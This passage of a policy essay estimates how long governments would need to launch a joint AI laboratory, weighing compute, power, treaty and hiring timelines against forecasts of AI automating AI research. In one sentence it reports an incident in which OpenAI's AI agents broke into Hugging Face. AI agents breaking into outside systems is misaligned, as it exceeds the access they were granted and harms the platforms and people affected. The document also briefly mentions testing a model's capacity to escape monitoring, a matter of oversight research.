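A first cluster equivalent to 100,000 H100s would be a small order, at about half a percent of the world's total at the end of 2025. Some founding governments could also require their suppliers to serve the project first. A site the size of Abilene would need ten times as many chips, and the delay to existing customers would be much more noticeable.

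Electricity may be the harder problem. Neon Vagabond's *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big* reports that the backlog for gas turbines stretches into the early 2030s. It also reports that a typical solar, wind or battery project takes about five years, and a transmission line about ten. At least three Stargate sites use their own gas plants to avoid waiting for a grid connection, but they then depend on pipelines. In September 2026, Oracle warned the developer of its New Mexico site that events outside its control might delay payments. *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center* (Wheatley, 2026) links the warning to trouble with the gas supply. Oracle says the 2.45-gigawatt site is still on schedule for 2028.

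A founding government could avoid much of this by offering a closed power station or factory that still has its grid connection. The government would also need local consent. In a March 2026 Gallup poll cited in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map*, 71% of American adults opposed AI data centres in their area. Industrial Info Resources' *Abilene's Stargate Project Campus Leads Texas' $89.5 Billion* reports that Texas now has a moratorium on new approvals. A moratorium hurts newcomers more than companies whose sites are already under construction.

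Export licences could add months, depending on where the site is. American rules have generally let close allies buy AI chips without individual licences. Gulf states have waited longer. The United States announced large chip deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates in May 2025 but approved the first sales to their state-backed AI companies only in November. A project that included China would need the United States to change its policy first.

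Security is the hardest of these delays to estimate, because nobody has built a frontier-size data centre that can withstand a determined state. The project would have to vet builders, inspect equipment before installing it and control who could enter. Doing this badly can add years. Construction of the American embassy in Moscow began in 1979 and stopped in 1985, after the Americans found listening devices in the structure. They replaced the top floors using their own vetted workers, and the building opened in 2000. The delay should be much shorter for a data centre in a friendly country. An extra 6 to 12 months seems a reasonable guess for a high level of protection, but it could be too low.

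Members may also disagree about which country is safest. IFP, an American think tank, argues for sites in the United States because American intelligence agencies are best able to protect them. Other members would have to weigh that against the risk of the American government seizing the machines.

### Building, renting or taking over

These estimates are counted from when the project has a budget and the authority to sign contracts. The estimates for building are the construction times at Abilene or the two Colossus sites, plus 3 to 6 months for contracts and permits and up to 12 months for security. They assume that chips and power equipment arrive on time. The estimates for takeovers are guesses.

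| | Months to first use | Security | Political cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Build on open land** | 19–34 | Best, because the project controls the design | Local opposition, and billions spent before any result |
| **Convert an existing building** | 7–26 | Good, if the building suits it | Similar, plus complaints about temporary generators |
| **Rent spare computers** | 1–3 | Weak, because the owner keeps physical access | Low at first, but the owner may be a rival |
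| **Rent computers not yet installed** | About 12 | Better, if the project can set conditions early | Low, though other customers lose out |
| **Take over a site by agreement** | 2–6 | Moderate, after inspection and changes of staff | Existing users need compensation or other computers |
| **Take over a site by law** | 6–18 | The same, with less help from the old staff | Lawsuits, and investors wary of building more |

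Anthropic's deal with SpaceX is the best evidence that a large computing site can be rented quickly. In May 2026 Anthropic secured all of the first Colossus site, with over 220,000 chips, for use within the month. It badly needed the chips because its revenue and usage had been growing at a rate of 80-fold a year, though it had planned for tenfold, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026).

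A joint project might not find another such site, because few owners have as much spare capacity as xAI did. xAI had been using its chips at only 11% of capacity, according to an internal memo that the Miami Herald (2026) cited, and it could run its own models on Colossus 2. The rent was also high. At the full rate reported in Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026), a year's rent is $15 billion, compared with about $12.9 billion to build the first Colossus, although the rent also covers part of Colossus 2.

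Even a short lease carries the security risks that worried the European planners, and inspectors can't easily check hardware that others have already installed. The project could keep its best models off rented computers, but that would postpone its first frontier run until it had a safer site.

Taking over an existing site would give the project working machines from the start, but it would disrupt other companies besides the owner. To take one building at Abilene, the project would have to deal with Crusoe, Oracle and OpenAI. Colossus 2 serves Anthropic and the coding company Cursor as well as its owner. Most of the largest sites are in the United States, so taking one over by law would usually depend on Congress, whatever the project's other members wanted.

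An unfinished site might be easier to get. OpenAI had planned to expand the Abilene site by 900 megawatts but changed its mind, and Microsoft took the adjacent site instead. A joint project could look for similar sites and save the months that a developer had already spent securing land and power. It would have to move as fast as Microsoft while also getting approval from a council of governments.

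The quickest sensible plan is to rent computers first, as Abecassis and colleagues suggest, and build a site in the meantime. In the invented example, an interim body that starts at signature has a site and budget by month 13 and its own computers by month 33. If renting spare computers took three months, they would be ready in month 16, but staff would not be ready until month 25, so recruitment would set the date of the first training run. A secure building on open land, started in month 13, would open between months 32 and 47.

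## Whether the start-up schedules fit the pace of AI

Even under the rent-first plan in the invented example, a joint AI project would not have a full research team until month 25. By late 2026, several forecasters expected AI to take over AI research sooner than that. A project that starts training after that happens may never catch up, because the leading company's AI would already be building its own successors.

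### What forecasters expected in late 2026

On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which estimates when AI will reach two milestones. The first is a "superhuman AI researcher", which a company has when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. The second is "top-expert-dominating AI", which beats top human experts at virtually all tasks and so could automate all white-collar work. The forecasters all think the first will probably arrive in 2027, and they put the chance of the second arriving before 2028 at 35–65%. The 2027 forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development much.

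Their methods give dates for the superhuman researcher ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement gives July or September 2027, depending on how they treat uncertainty. Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated point to late 2027, and its employees' estimates of how much AI helps them point to mid-2028. The group's full model, adjusted to match recent progress, gives February 2027.

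In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) projects that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the present acceleration keeps compounding, but calls this a naive extrapolation.

Both forecasts rely heavily on METR's study of Anthropic, so they are not independent. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. But the estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 times when it includes other companies' models. Progress on messier work may be slower.

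Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the exact figure is doubtful, but rating errors are unlikely to explain such a large rise.

These forecasts change quickly. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. In August Kokotajlo put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50%, and by November he expected one in 2027. Negotiators working on a treaty for several years would see many such revisions.

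Most forecasters have underestimated the pace of AI progress, though. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record on world events, underestimated AI the most. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and developments they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months.

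### Three routes to a first training run

Suppose leaders make the political decision in January 2027, which is optimistic. The months below come from the precedents where one fits, and the rest are guesses.

| Step | Treaty and new laboratory | Interim agreement and contractor | Moratorium, then laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Talks, up to signature** | 19 | 12 | 19 |
| **Ratification** | 15 | 0 | 15 |
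| **Registering chips** | – | – | 4 |
| **Site or contract** | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| **Hiring** | 12 | 2 | 12 |
| **Computers** | 26 | 6 | 26 |
| **Total in sequence** | 77 | 26 | 81 |

The assumptions are:

- **Talks.** CERN's founders took 19 months from the Paris meeting to the signing of the convention. An interim agreement should be quicker because it postpones the hardest disputes. CERN's provisional council had a mandate within 5 months, and Intelsat's agreement took 24. Twelve is a guess between them.
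- **Ratification.** CERN needed 15 months. The interim agreement copies Intelsat's, which two governments could bring into force by signing.
- **Registering chips.** MIRI's draft allows 120 days.
- **Site or contract.** CERN's provisional council chose Geneva in 5 months. Six months for agreeing a contract is a guess.
- **Hiring.** Both figures come from the invented example, since no precedent fits well.
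- **Computers.** The first large cluster at Abilene took 16 months, and 4 more for contracts and permits and 6 for security make 26. The contractor's 6 months come from the invented example.

Overlapping the steps shortens all three routes. The new laboratory needs 19 + 26 = 45 months if an interim body chooses the site during the talks, can spend money once the agreement is signed, and hires staff during construction. Renting computers for the first run cuts this to 19 + 12 = 31 months, because hiring then becomes the longest step. On the second route, governments can name the contractor in the agreement and settle its terms during the talks, as Intelsat's founders did with COMSAT. This route then takes 12 + 6 = 18 months.

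A moratorium can start before the treaty if governments use their own laws. The US law that created COMSAT took 15 months from Kennedy's promise to his signature, so national bans might start in month 15. The laboratory would follow in month 45, as on the first route.

| | In sequence | With overlap |
|---|---|---|
| **New laboratory, first run** | June 2033 | October 2030, or August 2029 on rented computers |
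| **Contractor, first run** | March 2029 | July 2028 |
| **Moratorium, start of ban** | November 2029 | April 2028 |
| **Moratorium, laboratory's first run** | October 2033 | October 2030 |

If a company gets a superhuman AI researcher in September 2027, even the contractor's first run would come ten months later. The new laboratory would be almost two years late on rented computers and more than three years late in its own building. The ban would start seven months late. The contractor would have a reasonable chance of starting in time only under the AI Futures method with the latest estimate, mid-2028.

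A longer timeline would change this a lot. If the AI Futures forecast proved as premature as the worst of the company leaders' predictions that Todd describes, the ten months from November 2026 to September 2027 would stretch to 30, ending in May 2029. The contractor would start ten months early, and a new laboratory on rented computers would be only three months late.

The schedule depends most on whether the interim body can spend large sums before ratification. If it can't, ratification adds 15 months to the new laboratory's 45, for a total of 60 (19 + 15 + 26). If ratification also takes 52 months, as it did for the chemical weapons treaty, the total is 97.

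On the contractor route, the length of the talks matters more. If governments agree as quickly as CERN's founders did on their provisional council, the first run could start in December 2027. At Intelsat's pace, it would start in July 2029. The 2027 date is a best case because the council had only a small planning budget to agree on.

The contractor route would also let governments start inspecting frontier models and deciding how to use them as soon as the agreement took effect, because the company would already have such models. A new laboratory would have no frontier model of its own until it had finished training one.

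### What a newcomer gains from better methods

Kaplan attributes the low training compute of most 2026 Claude models, under 10^26 FLOP, to rapid progress in training methods. The figure covers both pretraining and reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong.

This helps a project that starts on rented or borrowed computers. In the calculation, renting brings the new laboratory's first training run forward by 14 months. Cheaper training can't save much more time than that, because the project would still need time to hire people who know what to train.

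The know-how is harder to get. Anthropic's models take relatively little compute because of methods the company keeps secret. Using You's figure, Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in one quarter would pay for about 80 training runs of 10^26 FLOP at the rental price assumed for the European laboratory, with chips running at half speed. Some of that money goes to serving customers, but the comparison still shows that any one successful run accounts for only a small share of a leading company's compute bill.

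A newcomer can't reliably rediscover these methods through small experiments. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) points out that many improvements do little for small models and become valuable only in large ones. In a hypothetical example, one design makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10^20 FLOP but four times as efficient at 10^25. A team that tested it only at the smaller scale might reasonably drop it.

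Progress during the start-up period also helps everyone else. MIRI's draft cites a rate at which the compute needed to train a given model falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train in January 2027 would take about 1.6 × 10^24 in October 2030, when the new laboratory's own building opens. A thousand chips at half speed could train it in under six weeks. The laboratory would easily match the models that existed at its founding, but so would many companies, and the best models would be more capable by then.

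### Compute thresholds that stop catching frontier models

The same progress weakens bans that depend on a compute threshold. Even a limit of 10^26 FLOPs, a tenth of the one in Forethought's draft treaty, would miss most of the 2026 Claude models. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, says that relying on that limit left unregulated the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because Anthropic thinks it trains models more efficiently than they do.

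MAGIC and the MIRI draft both set their limits at 10^24 FLOP, which allows more time. If the compute needed to train a given model falls to a third each year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP in January 2027 would take less than 10^24 after about 50 months, in March 2031, and anyone could then legally train it. On the overlapping schedule, the laboratory that follows a moratorium would make its first run only five months before that date. On the sequential schedule, it would start more than two years after it.

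A reply in the backslashN discussion makes the fair objection that Kaplan's figure describes only "most" Claude models. The strongest may have taken more, perhaps 3 × 10^26, in which case the 10^24 limit would last about a year longer. Others in the discussion worry about secret projects. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposed international slowdown, would publish better training methods, relying on governments to monitor every group of computers large enough to use them. If smaller groups are enough, someone could use the published methods unnoticed, and the slowdown could not safely last as long.

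Counting FLOP is also a poor way to compare models. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) describes three successive Claude models with nearly identical pretraining results. Their scores on Anthropic's index of abilities rose from 130 to 133 to 140, apparently because of improvements in reinforcement learning. Kaplan warns that limiting only pretraining could push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety risks. Anthropic would rather base limits on tests of the finished model's abilities, its capacity to escape monitoring and the share of AI development that AI does itself.

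Those measures are closer to what governments fear but harder to enforce. Inspectors can count chips, but to test a model they need access to it after somebody has trained it. A moratorium based on such tests would need evaluators inside companies from the start, and the chemical weapons commission took years to prepare a much simpler inspectorate.

### Preparing now and using an existing lab

Governments can save time by writing the agreement before leaders decide to pursue it. Scientists did this for CERN, and Forethought has already drafted a treaty that officials could amend. If preparation cut the contractor talks from 12 months to 5, the first run would move from July 2028 to December 2027. If AI progressed more slowly than expected, governments would have wasted very little money on preparation.

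An interim body could also be ready to meet on the day the agreement is signed, with a list of sites, draft contracts and people willing to join. This would help a new laboratory most if governments had already arranged money for chips, since getting computers takes 26 of the 45 months in its schedule. But officials can't settle the political questions on their own. For example, the United States could still reject a voting rule they had drafted to give its allies real influence.

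Using an existing lab saves much more time, 27 months on the overlapping schedules. But the company that owns the lab gets stronger while governments negotiate. If the interim agreement takes effect in January 2028 and the company has had a superhuman AI researcher since September 2027, it may no longer need what the governments can offer. The governments would do better to seek access first.

Governments planning a joint project may already be able to get some access to leading companies' systems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. The governments could ask to send their own people, which would give the project some technical staff who understood a leading company's systems before it had to sign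 a contract. Companies might refuse evaluators from a possible future owner, so the governments would need to agree on strict rules about what these people could pass on.

### Slowing AI down first

The remaining option is to delay the deadline. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

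*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) called for companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. It proposed putting evaluators inside companies, having democratic governments and industry govern the pace together, and seeking coordination with China while keeping export controls. Amodei opposes a full pause.

In November Amodei also proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly stronger new model to help improve later ones. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially. As an experiment, Anthropic will voluntarily wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier.

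A wait of 60 to 90 days is much shorter than any of the start-up times. It would apply to each new model, but the total delay would be fairly small because researchers could keep using the previous model. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the rule would delay the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher by about 2 months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. This assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

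A tighter limit would allow more time. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies disclose how they use their compute and that independent auditors check the figures. Companies would then cap the share used to make models more capable. In one example, that share falls from 64% to about 20%, while the shares for customers and safety research grow. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year.

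The table below applies these estimates to a superhuman AI researcher due in September 2027. It treats Larsen and Dean's one-year estimate as a delay to that milestone.

| Slowdown from January 2027 | New date | Contractor's first run (July 2028) | New laboratory on rented computers (August 2029) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | September 2027 | 10 months late | 23 months late |
| **14-day wait** | About two weeks later | About 9.5 months late | About 22.5 months late |
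| **60–90 day wait** | November 2027 | 8 months late | 21 months late |
| **15% cap** | September 2028 | 2 months early | 11 months late |

Only the cap would give the contractor enough time to start up, and none of these measures would give a new laboratory enough. Larsen and Dean see the extra year mainly as a chance to negotiate a more lasting slowdown, which would have to cover the rest of the laboratory's start-up time.

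If Congress took as long to pass a waiting-period law as the US took to create COMSAT, the rule would start in April 2028. The forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher before then, so companies would have to start waiting voluntarily. Anthropic's offer of 14 days is a start, but Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, argues that it hardly slows the company, which needs to stop. Lifland's estimate of a two-week delay supports that criticism, though practice with a short wait may make a longer one easier to adopt.

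Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei thinks pausing is infeasible and would risk letting authoritarian states build the most powerful AI first. They disagree partly about how long it will take to make AI safe. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks this needs many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, and that an international agreement is therefore probably unavoidable.

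China's position affects the joint project's schedule regardless of who is right about safety. Scher and colleagues thought a full American pause would let a Chinese company catch up in around six months. A year-long slowdown is less drastic, but it could still use up much of the American lead. The United States and China have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is useful but falls far short of an agreement on how fast either country may develop AI.

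### Buying into the companies instead

Bostrom concludes that short timelines favour opening up the ownership of existing companies over founding a new body. Under this model, called open global investment, the companies would be widely owned and subject to government safety rules. Their boards would meet more often and have better resources for oversight, and the host government would promise not to seize the companies.

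A company could offer shares with different numbers of votes. In Bostrom's example, anyone could buy shares carrying one vote each, and people in countries that accepted a framework for responsible AI could buy shares carrying more. Each country might be limited to about 20%. The company could also spread its data centres across several countries to make a seizure harder.

Governments could start buying shares in AI companies almost immediately, since property law and stock markets already exist. Now that Anthropic's shares are publicly traded, a government investment fund could begin buying them without waiting for a treaty. This model also needs much less public money than a joint laboratory, and AI company leaders are less likely to oppose it.

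Bostrom argues that a project owned by shareholders around the world could also be fairer than an American national project. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. If Americans, who are about 4.2% of the world's people, owned a national project equally and nobody else owned any of it, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. Bostrom guesses that the coefficient for share ownership worldwide is 0.90 to 0.92, which is slightly more equal.

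A joint project could do about as well. The nine founders in Forethought's draft have roughly 9% of the world's people. If they owned the project equally per person, it would score about 0.91. The draft gives the United States more than an equal per-person share, but it also reserves some equity for other countries. Bostrom's comparison is therefore a better argument against a national project than against an international one.

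Buying shares would give most governments little control. The planned European laboratory's initial funding, roughly €1 billion, would have bought less than 0.1% of Anthropic at its value when it was listed. Bostrom's model would also require Anthropic's founders to give up some of their voting majority, which an ordinary share purchase cannot force them to do.

Some critics object that founders and early investors would become enormously rich by building technology that the critics believe puts everyone in danger. Bostrom replies that governments could tax the largest gains and that taking property from people who followed the existing rules would be unfair. But very high taxes would undermine the model, because it relies on owners expecting to keep a good part of what they earn.

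The model does not end the race either. If several companies compete, one that holds back a dangerous product may lose business to another. A single company would avoid this but concentrate power. China might also continue its own projects even if it held American shares, because the US government could still restrict what foreigners buy or use.

Bostrom expects government rules to deal with many of these dangers, and sees an advantage in requiring both the company and its host government to approve a risky step. But rules strict enough to slow the companies would lose some of the industry support that makes the model quick to adopt. Foreign shareholders would also depend on the US government to write and enforce those rules. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in September 2027, people who bought shares in January might have only one annual meeting to object at before then.

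Governments could buy shares now and still plan a joint project, and a stake might help them negotiate with a future contractor. But the legal protections Bostrom wants against seizure would make a compulsory merger harder. Governments that might later want to force a merger would have to decide whether to give up that option before they knew how quickly AI would advance.
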